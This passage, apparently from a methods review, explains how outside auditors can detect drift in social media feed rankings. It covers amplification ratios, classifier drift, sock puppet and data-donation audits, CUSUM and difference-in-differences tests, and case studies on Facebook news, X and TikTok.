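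These experiments used only posts that X's engagement ranking had already selected, so they could not show which values X was amplifying. The finding that engagement feeds emphasise individualistic values has the same weakness, because it is based on how strongly values appear in the feed, without a baseline for comparison. Hedonism, for example, may be prominent only because people post a lot of hedonistic content.

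Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, took supply into account. They collected posts from the accounts that 715 US users of X followed and estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the ranked feed. Conservation values had the largest positive coefficient (0.133), ahead of openness to change (0.034). The system demoted self-enhancement (−0.036) and self-transcendence (−0.054). Individualistic values as a whole still came out slightly ahead, but the most amplified group, conservation, emphasises order and tradition. The two studies also differ in their participants, dates and scoring models, so supply may not explain the whole contrast.

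### Engagement ranking against two baselines

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with a chronological feed and with users' stated preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The extension hid the page while it collected the tweets. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

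The table gives the average difference between the feeds in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
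| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

The last two rows show why the choices of baseline and content both matter. Overall, people liked the engagement feed's selection slightly better than the chronological one. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection, and the difference in expressed anger reached 0.75. An audit that measured only overall satisfaction would have missed this.

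Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of about twenty. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing opponents' tweets and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Moving a feed closer to users' wishes can therefore make it more one-sided.

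This third feed is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Milli and colleagues did not plan the analysis in advance, and engagement ranking had already chosen about half of the tweets the feed could draw from. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. The audit covers a single fortnight, so it measures a gap between feeds rather than drift. An auditor would have to repeat it with the same questions and similar participants to see whether the gap was growing.

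Epstein and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using a values questionnaire. Participants' values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values X amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people reply to posts they disagree with and that X counts the replies as interest. They have not tested this explanation with an experiment, and their records of individual behaviour cover only 961 engagements by 149 people.

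### When the measuring instrument drifts

A study that lasts for years may need to replace its classifier (the model that labels posts), and the new version can make a feed's values appear to drift even if they haven't changed. In *Whose Values?*, further training raised GPT-4o's agreement with people from 0.165 to 0.294, so an update can change the scores considerably.

Suppose 10% of available posts and 15% of those in the feed are angry, and neither figure changes. The old classifier catches 70% of angry posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The new one catches 85% and wrongly flags 8%.

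| | True value | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry share of available posts | 10% | 11.5% | 15.7% |
| Angry share of the feed | 15% | 14.8% | 19.6% |
| Amplification ratio | 1.50 | 1.28 | 1.25 |

The feed appears to have become almost five points angrier. The ratio barely changes because the same errors affect its numerator and denominator, which is another reason to prefer the ratio. But both versions understate the true ratio.

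The simplest remedy is to use one version of the classifier throughout, with the same instructions and settings. A company can change or retire a model it hosts, so a model the auditor can download and store is safer. Bouchaud and colleagues, for example, identified toxic tweets with an open-source classifier and checked it against tweets they had labelled by hand.

The auditor should also rescore a fixed set of old posts in every wave. Since the posts haven't changed, any change in their scores must come from the instrument. If the instrument has to be updated, the auditor can run both the old and new versions on the stored posts from every earlier wave and recalculate the whole series with the new one. Rescoring requires keeping each post's images and linked pages as well as its text.

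Neither measure protects against changes in language. People invent slang, use old words ironically and disguise terms that they expect a platform to penalise. A fixed classifier will gradually miss more of these posts, yet it will keep giving the old posts the same scores. To catch this, people need to label a fresh random sample from each wave without knowing when the posts appeared or which feed they came from. The labels show what share of angry posts the classifier now catches (c) and what share of other posts it wrongly flags (f). The auditor can then correct the measured share:

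true share = (measured share − f) ÷ (c − f)

For the new classifier's reading of the feed, this gives (0.1955 − 0.08) ÷ (0.85 − 0.08) = 0.15, which is correct. Human raters' standards can also shift, so each batch should include some posts from earlier waves. Several people should rate each post, because individual raters often disagree about values.

### Deciding which values to measure

One objection to this approach is that choosing which values to measure is itself a value judgement. An auditor who tracks hostility but not humour has decided which changes count. Using Schwartz's list does not avoid this problem. *Value Alignment* acknowledges that the list may miss values specific to a culture or to social media, that other lists would also work, and that the paper's language model may overstate values common in Western countries.

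The choice is especially open to abuse if the auditor makes it after seeing the data. An auditor who tests 19 independent measures at the usual 5% threshold has a 62% chance of finding at least one apparent change even if nothing has changed, and could then report only the measures that appeared to change.

Auditors can limit this by registering several measures and their planned analysis before collecting any feeds. Milli and colleagues registered their 26 outcomes in advance, and their significant results held under a stricter test that corrected for the number of comparisons. They also reported that the engagement feed left readers angrier, more anxious and sadder, although they had predicted the opposite.

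Registering the measures lets critics object to them before the results are known, though it doesn't make the choice of measures neutral. People who disagree about what a good feed looks like can each nominate measures, and the auditor can report all of them without deciding which changes are improvements. The list may still omit a value that later turns out to matter, but if the auditor has kept the original posts, someone else can score them for it.

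## Collecting feeds from outside the platform, and how long the findings last

Auditors outside the platform can get data in three ways. They can run sock puppets, which are scripted test accounts. They can collect real people's feeds, either through data donation, in which users hand over their record of what a platform showed them, or with a browser extension that records the screens of a panel of volunteers. They can also query the research interfaces that some platforms provide for searching public posts.

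| Method | What an auditor can see | What an auditor can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Sock puppet accounts | The whole feed, in order, for an account with a known history | How often real people behave like the account |
| Data donation and browser panels | Feeds that real people received | The feeds of people who decline or drop out |
| Research interfaces | Public posts and some of their statistics | Which users a post reached, and in what position |

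### What each method can and cannot see

The main advantage of a sock puppet is that the auditor knows everything it has done. If two accounts receive different feeds, and chance can't explain the gap, the cause must be something the auditor made them do differently. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter, notes that accounts that don't engage with posts show what a system recommends before user activity influences it.

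But automated accounts can be poor substitutes for people. *Auditing the audits* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2024) contrasts two kinds of research on YouTube. Studies using automated accounts, some of which followed recommendations blindly, found that watching conspiracy videos led YouTube to recommend more of them. Studies of real browsing records found that recommendations were not the main reason people watched extreme content. Both findings can be true, because the automated accounts showed what YouTube would recommend and the browsing records showed what people watched.

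Sock puppets also take a lot of staff time. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, covered four topics in one location for ten days, and staff had to monitor the accounts continuously. Each account was new and had a single interest, whereas real teenagers usually have several.

Recording real people's feeds avoids these problems, but the people who take part are unusual. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) required participants to use Facebook, Reddit or X in Chrome on a desktop computer. Recruiters contacted more than 250,000 people to get a sample of 9,386, and only 3.7% of those who completed the screening survey ended up in the study. A desktop panel also can't show what people see in a phone app, and about two-thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, according to *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026).

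Data donation can reach phone users, but many people who agree to donate never finish. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a comparison in which TikTok users were less likely to complete a donation than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram. In a repeated audit, a change in who takes part can be mistaken for a change in the feed.

Large platforms run research interfaces partly because EU law gives researchers a right to public data. These interfaces return posts rather than feeds, so they can't show what a ranking system chose for anyone. An auditor could still use them to estimate the supply of content, which is the denominator of the amplification ratio, but the data have large gaps. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used two sock puppet accounts to record more than 4,000 posts from TikTok's For You feed and Instagram's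 Explore feed, then looked for the same posts in the companies' research interfaces. Both feeds recommend only public posts, yet up to about half of the posts were missing, as was up to about 83% of the accompanying data. In one example, Instagram sent 236 pieces of data about a post to the user's browser, while Meta's research interface offered 100 of them.

The accounts mainly watched political content, so the gaps may differ for other subjects. Both companies have also since changed what they count as public several times. A supply estimate based on these interfaces could therefore change from one wave to the next even if the supply stays the same.

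### Designing an audit that others can repeat

Sock puppets are the natural starting point for a repeated audit because a script, unlike a person, can stay the same over time. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) used a simple fixed script on YouTube. From 17 January to 10 April 2022, three machines ran 180 sessions a day. In each session, an automated browser opened the News section, picked a video at random, watched it for about five minutes and let autoplay choose the next four. At each step, it also recorded the other videos that YouTube recommended.

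To measure the effect of a particular action, the auditor needs pairs of accounts. The control account and the test account in each pair start with the same settings and run at the same time, so news events and platform changes affect both. The test account does one thing differently, such as liking videos about food.

Kaplan and colleagues developed a stronger version of this design for TikTok. They copied the viewing history of one account to several new accounts. To check the method, they compared the next 200 videos TikTok had queued for the original, four copies and three accounts with no history. The copies had about as many cooking videos queued as the original, and considerably more than the accounts with no history. In a later experiment, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16% for copies that skipped it and 4.75% for copies that marked it "Not interested".

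Copying could also help an audit of value drift, because the definition requires users with the same histories. An auditor could give new accounts the same history in every wave, although the videos in it would age and some would disappear.

Even identical accounts receive different videos, partly because ranking systems include some randomness. The auditor therefore needs a noise run, in which both accounts in a pair do the same thing. A real effect has to be larger than the difference between their feeds in that run.

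Noise also determines how many accounts an audit needs. Suppose that the share of political videos varies across identical accounts with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point change between two waves, at the usual 5% threshold. The number of accounts required in each wave is:

2 × (2.8 × 5 ÷ 2)² = 98

With only four accounts in each wave, the audit could reliably detect only changes of about 10 points.

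Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, applied the same idea to groups. They trained ten accounts to appear left-leaning and ten to appear right-leaning, then looked for videos whose comment sections differed more between the groups than within them. All the accounts saw largely the same comments, but the order differed substantially on a quarter of the videos.

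Before collecting any comments, Yan and Wu checked whether TikTok's recommendations to each account reflected its intended political leaning. Of the 20 accounts, 17 passed. In a pilot, passively watching partisan videos had not been enough to train the accounts, so Yan and Wu began by searching for partisan channels on the final ones. Without this check, an auditor could mistake a failure of training for evidence that a platform ignores political leaning.

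Auditors also have to decide whether to reuse accounts. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once so that nothing carried over between runs. Single-use accounts suit an audit of drift, because an account that runs all year keeps adding to its history, but they may not show how a system treats established users.

### Repeating TikTok audits after three and a half years

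Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier audits of what personalises TikTok's For You feed, mainly a 2022 study by Boeker and Urman and a 2024 study by Vombatkere and colleagues. This was hard because the original audits weren't designed to be repeated. The replication took about nine person-months over five months.

Some of the obstacles came from the earlier studies. One team had published incomplete code, and the other's code was no longer available. One script made accounts look for a sports event that had taken place years before. TikTok had changed too. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 was a live stream, and the structure of the web pages changed several times during the project. TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit.

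The new audit tested 17 scenarios in January and February 2025. In each one, a control account and a test account watched up to 250 videos per session, over four sessions about a day apart.

| Question | Earlier audits | 2025 audit |
|---|---|---|
| How similar are the feeds of two accounts that behave identically? | 35% | About 10% |
| Which action personalises the feed most? | Following a creator | Watching a video for longer |
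| Does watching more than 75% of a video add much? | No | Yes, especially replaying it to 400% of its length |
| What share of videos matches the account's interests? | 30–50% | About 36% |

When the researchers requested their TikTok accounts' records under EU privacy law, they found an almost complete viewing history, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same happened with ordinary accounts that used only the website. The ranking system may have ignored likes and follows made on the website, in which case the audit could not measure their usual effect. Its results therefore may not mean that TikTok now relies more on viewing time and less on likes and follows.

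Differences in method could explain other changes. In some of the earlier scripts, accounts spent less time watching videos that matched their interests than other videos, which may have hidden the effect of viewing time. Even the fall in similarity from 35% to 10% is uncertain, because control accounts with the same settings had similarities of 25% to 38% in the runs that tested location.

The choice of metric alone also changed the conclusions. Mosnar and colleagues compared videos by their hashtags, with a strict and a lenient measure. If two videos share two of ten hashtags, the strict measure gives a similarity of 20%, while the lenient measure gives 100% because any shared hashtag counts as a full match. By the strict measure, feeds in most other countries were only about a tenth as similar to US feeds as US feeds were to each other. By the lenient measure, those feeds were about 65%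 similar to US feeds, and US feeds were 80% to 90% similar to each other. Depending on the measure, an auditor could report that location transforms the feed or that it makes a moderate difference.

A third metric reversed the ranking of actions. The researchers expected personalised feeds to contain more niche videos, so they measured how far the average play count fell between the first 125 videos and the last 125. It fell by 67% for accounts that liked or followed at random, against 18% for their controls. For accounts that watched random videos for longer, it fell by only 2%, against 38% for their controls. By this metric, likes and follows had a strong effect, but watching for longer did not have the expected effect. Neither ranking is well established. The lenient hashtag measure, which put watching first, changed by only one or two percentage points, and each scenario had only one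 or two pairs of accounts.

Applying one metric to both periods would have removed part of this uncertainty, but it would have required the videos from the original audits. Mosnar and colleagues point out that without an archive of what accounts saw, nobody can redo the old calculations or tell whether the content or the algorithm has changed. They published their own code and data for this reason.

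### Movement within an account's feed

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), at the same institute, later ran a larger audit of TikTok in the United States, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. They used 68 accounts controlled by a language model, GPT-4.1. The model classified each video as matching the account's assigned interests or not, based on the video's description and a transcript of its soundtrack. The account watched matching videos in full, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the others after a second or two. On 350 videos that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model identified the topic correctly 95% to 98% of the time.

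The researchers define personalisation drift as a gradual change in the proportion of certain videos in a user's feed, and they measured three kinds.

| Kind of personalisation drift | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Preference-aligned | Videos that match the account's interests and unrelated videos |
| Polarisation-topic | Videos on a contested topic and videos on a neutral one (cooking) |
| Polarisation-stance | Videos that support a position and videos that oppose it |

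In September 2025, 32 accounts started with an interest in both cooking and one contested topic. Videos matching their interests quickly rose to about 70% of the feed, but almost all of them were about cooking. Another 32 accounts started with only a contested topic, although they still watched and liked cooking videos that appeared. Over 15 days, the eight accounts assigned to each topic saw these totals:

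| Contested topic | Videos on the topic |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Cooking eventually dominated the feeds of accounts interested in the first three topics, but never overtook politics. Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses topics associated with misinformation. The popularity of cooking could explain part of the pattern but is unlikely to explain all of it, because vaccination videos almost disappeared even though the leading vaccination hashtags were about as popular as the political ones.

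Accounts that took one side of US politics mostly kept receiving videos from that side. In January 2026, the researchers used four more accounts to watch videos from both sides for nine days. The share of videos in the accounts' feeds that opposed right-wing politics rose from about 85% to 90%. This small shift in a few accounts could have come from news events, and TikTok's US business also changed owners that month.

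None of these results is evidence of value drift, because personalisation alone could have produced them. To test for value drift, an auditor would have to repeat the whole procedure later with new accounts and compare the results. Cooking began to dominate the flat-earth accounts' feeds after about five days. If that took ten days a year later, something about the platform would have changed, though it could be the supply of videos rather than the ranking system.

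### How account settings change the result

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used a simulation to test how much an audit depends on the way researchers set up their accounts. They trained a model on likes and retweets that volunteers had donated, then built timelines for 6,363 French Twitter accounts over 15 days. One version ranked tweets by predicted engagement and the other put the newest first. The ranking formula stayed the same, so any difference between simulated audits came from the audit settings.

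The table shows the median age of the tweets in each timeline. The last column is the median age in the ranked timeline divided by the median age in the chronological one.

| Setting | Chronological | Ranked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that follow 10 to 100 others | 166 minutes | 287 minutes | 1.7 |
| Accounts that follow a realistic number | 47 minutes | 271 minutes | 5.8 |
| Sessions of 10 tweets | 25 minutes | 269 minutes | 10.8 |
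| Sessions of 50 tweets | 67 minutes | 271 minutes | 4.1 |

An account that follows few others has few new tweets to show, so even its chronological timeline contains old ones. Collecting more tweets per session also brings in older ones. If an auditor collected 10 tweets per session in one wave and 50 in the next, Twitter's ranking would seem to favor older tweets less than half as much as before.

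Fixed settings prevent this but can still be unrealistic. An earlier audit used accounts that followed fewer than 60 others, while three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150. The volunteers' median session was 30 tweets.

Accounts that all share one political leaning would also give a misleading picture of the whole service. Across all simulated users, tweets from far-right members of parliament got about 70% more views under engagement ranking. But far-left users saw 42% more tweets from Communist members and 31% fewer from centrist ones.

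These figures come from a simulation that left out recommendations from strangers and did not learn from users' behaviour, so they don't describe the real Twitter. Evidence from the live service supports the broader point that an account's network matters. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2026) ran 20 automated accounts during the 2022 US midterm elections and obtained complete data from 18. They needed automated accounts to compare each account's ranked and chronological timelines, because Twitter's data interface never included the ranked one. The politics of the people an account followed influenced its feed's slant most, while ranking added a small shift to the right for every group. If an auditor let the accounts' follow networks change between waves, the change could easily hide a difference in ranking.

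### How quickly findings expire

Many audits are old by the time they are published. Duskin and colleagues published their results more than three years after the election, and the YouTube audit of spring 2022 came out in November 2026. They can serve as baselines for later work, but they are weak evidence of what a platform does now.

It is hard to say how long a finding lasts. Mosnar and colleagues repeated some of their TikTok scenarios within weeks and found no significant differences, but several findings from the earlier audits no longer held after three and a half years. They also warn that audits only days apart can produce different results because different content has become popular.

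Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured more directly how long audit findings last, although for language models rather than feeds. Facchini asked models from five companies whether to invest in a startup, and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. The test ran in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

Companies had retired two of the four first-wave models within a year, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The fourth, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name but behaved differently. Its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for French names over white American ones, previously 0.30, had disappeared. No single change passed the strictest statistical test, but a joint test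 of all nine measured effects showed that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005).

The October run provided an estimate of noise. For elite universities, the change over a year was about ten times the change over the next five weeks. For female founders, the two changes were about the same size, so the yearly change could be noise. The main bias kept its direction, with all 16 runs favouring founders from elite universities, but its size was less stable. In one Anthropic model, the preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks.

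Facchini concludes that auditors should repeat an audit when the model changes rather than on a fixed date. This is harder to do for feeds, because a platform may change its ranking without announcing it, whereas language models have names and published retirement dates.

A more practical approach is to run a few accounts every week and do a full audit when their results change by more than the noise, or when the company announces a change. Four new accounts a week would detect only large jumps at first. But after 25 weeks the auditor would have data from 100 accounts, which in the earlier example was enough to detect a 2-point difference between one half of the year and the next. Frequent collection also helps show when a change happened, and it lets the auditor repair scripts as the site changes rather than rebuild them years later.

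Audits that rely on a language model can also expire when that model is shut down. Pecher and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to control their accounts and label the videos, and OpenAI has scheduled the version Facchini tested to shut down on 14 January 2027.

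## Separating ranking changes from changes in content and users

Suppose hostile posts made up 15% of what people saw on a service in January and 21% in December. The ranking system may have begun to rank hostile posts higher, people may have written more of them, or the audience may have changed. An auditor who recorded the posts available for ranking and some facts about the users can calculate roughly how much each cause contributed. Without those records, the auditor has the much harder task of looking for a change in a series of public numbers and then ruling out other explanations.

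### Dividing a change among content, users and ranking

If hostile posts rose from 10% to 14% of the available posts while their share of the feed rose from 15% to 21%, the amplification ratio was 1.5 in both months (15 ÷ 10 and 21 ÷ 14). The feed became more hostile only in step with the supply, so the ranking did not drift. If the supply stayed at 10%, the ratio rose from 1.5 to 2.1, so the ranking favoured hostile posts more strongly than before.

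A constant ratio is only a rule of thumb, because an unchanged formula may produce a different ratio when the supply of hostile posts changes. It might instead keep the odds ratio constant. In January, the odds that a post was hostile were 1.59 times as high in the feed as among the available posts. The same odds ratio in December would put hostile posts at 20.5% of the feed instead of 21%. The difference is small here, but it can be larger when a kind of post is common, so it is worth calculating both.

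A change in the audience can produce the same rise. Suppose hostile posts make up 24% of heavy users' feeds and 9% of light users' feeds. If heavy users grow from 40% to 80% of the audience, the average goes from 15% to 21% even though nobody's feed has changed. To correct for this, the auditor measures each group separately in December and then averages the groups in their January proportions:

corrected share = (0.4 × 24%) + (0.6 × 9%) = 15%

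In practice, content, users and ranking usually change together. The average share of hostile posts is then a sum over groups of users:

S = Σ (w × s × A)

Here w is a group's share of the audience, s is the hostile share of the posts available to that group, and A is the group's amplification ratio. The auditor can replace January's values with December's one at a time and measure how much the average changes.

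| Values used | Heavy users' share of the audience | Hostile share of available posts (heavy, light) | Ratio | Hostile share of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from January | 40% | 16%, 6% | 1.5 | 15% |
| December users | 50% | 16%, 6% | 1.5 | 16.5% |
| December users and content | 50% | 18%, 7% | 1.5 | 18.75% |
| All from December | 50% | 18%, 7% | 1.68 | 21% |

In this example, the change in users accounts for 1.5 points of the rise, and content and ranking account for 2.25 points each. These figures depend on the order of the steps. If the auditor replaced the ratio first, ranking would account for only 1.8 points. An auditor should therefore choose the order in advance or report the range of results across orders.

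The correction adjusts only for differences that the auditor has measured. It doesn't distinguish between two heavy users with different tastes, and it doesn't account for the effect of users' growing histories. Test accounts with fixed histories avoid the second problem.

The table also counts as content any changes that the ranking itself caused in what creators post or whom users follow.

### Finding a change in a series of numbers

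Outsiders often start an audit after someone has complained, when it is too late to collect the earlier feeds. They may have only public counts over time, such as weekly views or likes.

If they know when the ranking may have changed, they can use an interrupted time series. This method fits a trend to the data before the date and checks whether the later data depart from it:

y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D + error

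Here t is the week, T is the week of the change, and D is 0 before T and 1 afterwards. c measures a sudden jump, and d measures a change in slope. Suppose hostile posts had been growing by 0.1 percentage points a week, and stood at 15% when a company announced a new ranking system and at 18% ten weeks later. The old trend alone would have brought them to 16%, so the estimated effect is two percentage points of the three-point rise.

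This estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued, and an election or an outage in the same week could make that false. Difference-in-differences helps by subtracting the change in a comparison series that the new ranking should not have affected, such as posts about cooking. It assumes that the two series would otherwise have moved in parallel.

When the date of a ranking change is unknown, a change-point test can search for it. A simple version tries every week as a possible break and picks the one where separate trends before and after it fit the data much better than a single trend. Because it tries so many dates, it needs a stricter threshold than a test of one date chosen in advance.

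The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, is better suited to slow change. The auditor first uses a baseline period to estimate the measure's mean and standard deviation, then expresses each later week as z, the number of standard deviations above that mean. The test keeps a running total that starts at zero:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The allowance, k, stops ordinary fluctuations from adding up. The test raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, h. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5. To detect a fall, the auditor runs a second total with the sign of z reversed.

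Suppose a feed drifts by 0.1 standard deviations a week. Without any noise, the total would grow like this:

| Week | z | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The test raises an alarm at week 15, although noise in real data would make it somewhat earlier or later. A rule that requires a single week to be three standard deviations above the baseline would not raise an alarm until about week 30.

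Comparing each week with the one before would almost never reveal this drift. The expected difference is always 0.1 standard deviations, while the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4. A test at the usual 5% threshold would flag about one week in 20, hardly more often than if there were no drift. CUSUM detects the drift because it accumulates the small differences from a fixed baseline.

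With these settings, CUSUM raises a false alarm about once every 930 weeks if each week's noise is independent of the last. Social media data often violate this assumption because a big story can dominate feeds for a month. The auditor can model the dependence or raise the threshold. Running the test on the amplification ratio, corrected for the mix of users, also makes more sense than running it on the raw share.

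### Facebook's treatment of news

From February 2021 to January 2025, Facebook had a policy of showing people less news and political content. The company announced the main steps, which makes the policy a useful check on these methods.

*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) examined 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025, and 7.9 billion reactions to them. A change-point method that did not use the dates of Facebook's announcements found 11 breaks, seven of them after the policy began. The table gives the paper's estimates for some of the periods between breaks.

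| Period | Average reactions per news post | Nearby changes by Meta |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,397 | Began testing reductions (February 2021) |
| July 2021 to April 2022 | 1,793 | Expanded the tests (August 2021) |
| April to October 2022 | 1,185 | Extended reductions to more users (May), then to all (July) |
| October 2022 to June 2023 | 845 | Made further reductions (April 2023) |
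| June 2023 to April 2024 | 520 | Blocked news in Canada (August 2023) |
| April to December 2024 | 633 | |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 1,193 | Ended the policy (January 2025) |

Reactions fell by about 78% from the first of these periods to the lowest. The news organisations had not cut back their posting, and weekly changes in how much they posted did not correlate significantly with reactions.

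The match between the breaks and the announcements is weaker evidence than it looks. Talaga and colleagues found 399 policy announcements by the company over the nine years, about one every eight days, so almost any break would fall close to one. The likely date range for the spring 2022 break also ended two days before the May announcement they pair with it. Companies often test changes before announcing them, which could explain the gap, but the break could also have had other causes.

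A comparison with 21 non-news pages, including those of Walmart, Netflix and the NFL, provides better evidence. Talaga and colleagues used a difference-in-differences calculation based on ratios:

effect = (news after ÷ news before) ÷ (non-news after ÷ non-news before)

Before 2021, the trends for news and non-news pages did not differ significantly. Afterwards, reactions to non-news posts rose by 78% while reactions to news fell by 78%, so news lost about 88% relative to other pages (0.22 ÷ 1.78 ≈ 0.12). This comparison rules out a general collapse in activity on Facebook. However, the 88% figure probably overstates the effect of the policy, because a feed has a limited number of places and other pages may have gained some of those that news lost.

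Talaga and colleagues also checked whether people had simply lost interest in news. The share of Americans who got news on Facebook rose from 28% to 32% after 2021, and visits to the news organisations' own websites did not fall in parallel with reactions. Reactions recovered around the time the policy ended, but only for outlets of low and medium quality. Donald Trump's election and return to office may have contributed to that recovery.

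Together, these findings are strong evidence that Facebook's ranking reduced the reach of news. The size of the reduction is less certain because the study counted reactions rather than views, and people may also have reacted less often to the news they did see.

McNally and Bastos (2025), in *The News Feed is not a Black Box*, used about a million *Guardian* articles to study the period from 2011 to 2020. They listed 52 known updates to Facebook's ranking and coded each by its likely impact and by whether it favoured trusted news. The updates correlated most strongly with engagement about three weeks later, a delay that would fit a gradual rollout.

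McNally and Bastos used a Granger causality test to check whether past updates and past engagement together predict engagement better than past engagement alone. The result was significant for news (p = 0.033) but not for opinion, sport, arts or lifestyle. They concluded that changes in ranking affected hard news more than other subjects.

The statistical support for this is weak. A standard correction for five tests would require a p-value below 0.01. A significant result for news but not for sport also does not show that the two differ.

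In *Auditing Facebook Algorithms*, an earlier version of the work, McNally and Bastos (2022) reported that two-thirds of the unusual spikes and dips in engagement with news fell in 2016, mostly in June. They linked these to Facebook's decision to favour posts from friends and family, announced on 29 June. But the UK's vote to leave the European Union on 23 June is a clear rival explanation, since the *Guardian* is a British newspaper. The study had no second newspaper or group of non-news pages that might have separated the effects of the two events. Its Facebook data also covered only about 600,000 of the million articles, and many articles from before 2014 were missing.

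### A jump in engagement on X

Graham and Andrejevic looked for changes in engagement with Elon Musk's posts on X during the US election campaign. They used CUSUM to find the date when engagement departed most sharply from its previous average. That date was 13 July 2024, when Musk, who owns X, endorsed Donald Trump shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump.

They then compared Musk's account with other prominent accounts before and after that date. Iyer reports in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (2024) that Musk's posts were already getting about 4.4 million more views each than posts from the other accounts. After the break, they gained roughly another 6.4 million views each, beyond any rise on the other accounts. Views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, and Graham reports that retweets rose by 238% and likes by 186%.

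Graham and Andrejevic suggest that X may have changed its ranking to favour Musk. But the date their test identified was also the date of a major news event in which Musk took part. A difference-in-differences comparison would control for a general rise in political interest, but not for a rise in interest in Musk.

The figures give reason to suspect that user interest played a part. Taken at face value, they imply that each view of a Musk post produced about 42% more retweets and 20% more likes than before. If X had simply shown the same kinds of posts to more people, reactions per view would probably have stayed level or fallen. Stronger reactions could also have raised views without any new favouritism, because engagement ranking promotes posts that people retweet and like. The figures don't rule out a deliberate boost as well.

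The partisan comparison was weaker. Graham and Andrejevic collected 56,184 posts from five prominent Republican accounts and five Democratic ones, and found a break on 14 July. The Republican accounts gained about 950,000 more views per post than the Democratic ones, but the difference in retweets was not significant. With only five accounts on each side, one or two popular figures could have produced the gap. X had also restricted researchers' access to data, so the collection may have missed some posts.

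Older evidence makes favouritism towards Musk's circle plausible, but it does not show that the ranking changed in July 2024. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* measured how often accounts appeared in the ranked feeds of 376 Twitter users before the company became X. It found that accounts Musk had interacted with reached an average of 1.5 more of those users than similar accounts did. Because the study recorded what appeared in feeds, it measured the ranking system more directly than counts of likes and views can. But Musk may have been drawn to accounts that were already gaining popularity.

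### TikTok in the United States after its change of owners

On 22 January 2026, TikTok's US business passed to a joint venture controlled by American investors. Within days, users complained that the app was suppressing posts critical of Trump, posts about the immigration agency ICE, and posts about Alex Pretti and Renee Good, who had been shot dead in Minneapolis.

Eight academics checked these claims in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026). They tracked public videos containing political keywords, such as "ice", "trump" and "epstein", and compared them with videos about recipes and the Oscars. Posts on all these subjects fell to almost zero on 25 January and then recovered. Total views also collapsed, then began to rebound. TikTok had reported a server outage that day, during a winter storm that cut power across much of the eastern United States.

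The dramatic fall right after the takeover affected recipe and Oscars videos as well as political ones, so the outage is a much more likely explanation. An interrupted time series that covered only political videos and put the break at 22 January would have found the fall but not shown that it extended beyond politics.

However, the comparison could not rule out a change in ranking. The keyword "ice" covers videos for and against the agency, so if TikTok had demoted one side and promoted the other, the total might not have changed. The researchers had no record of what individual users saw, so they could not test the complaint that politics had disappeared from users' feeds. A TikTok spokeswoman said the new owners had not changed the algorithm, according to NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). But the deal provides for retraining the algorithm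 on Americans' data, which could itself cause drift.

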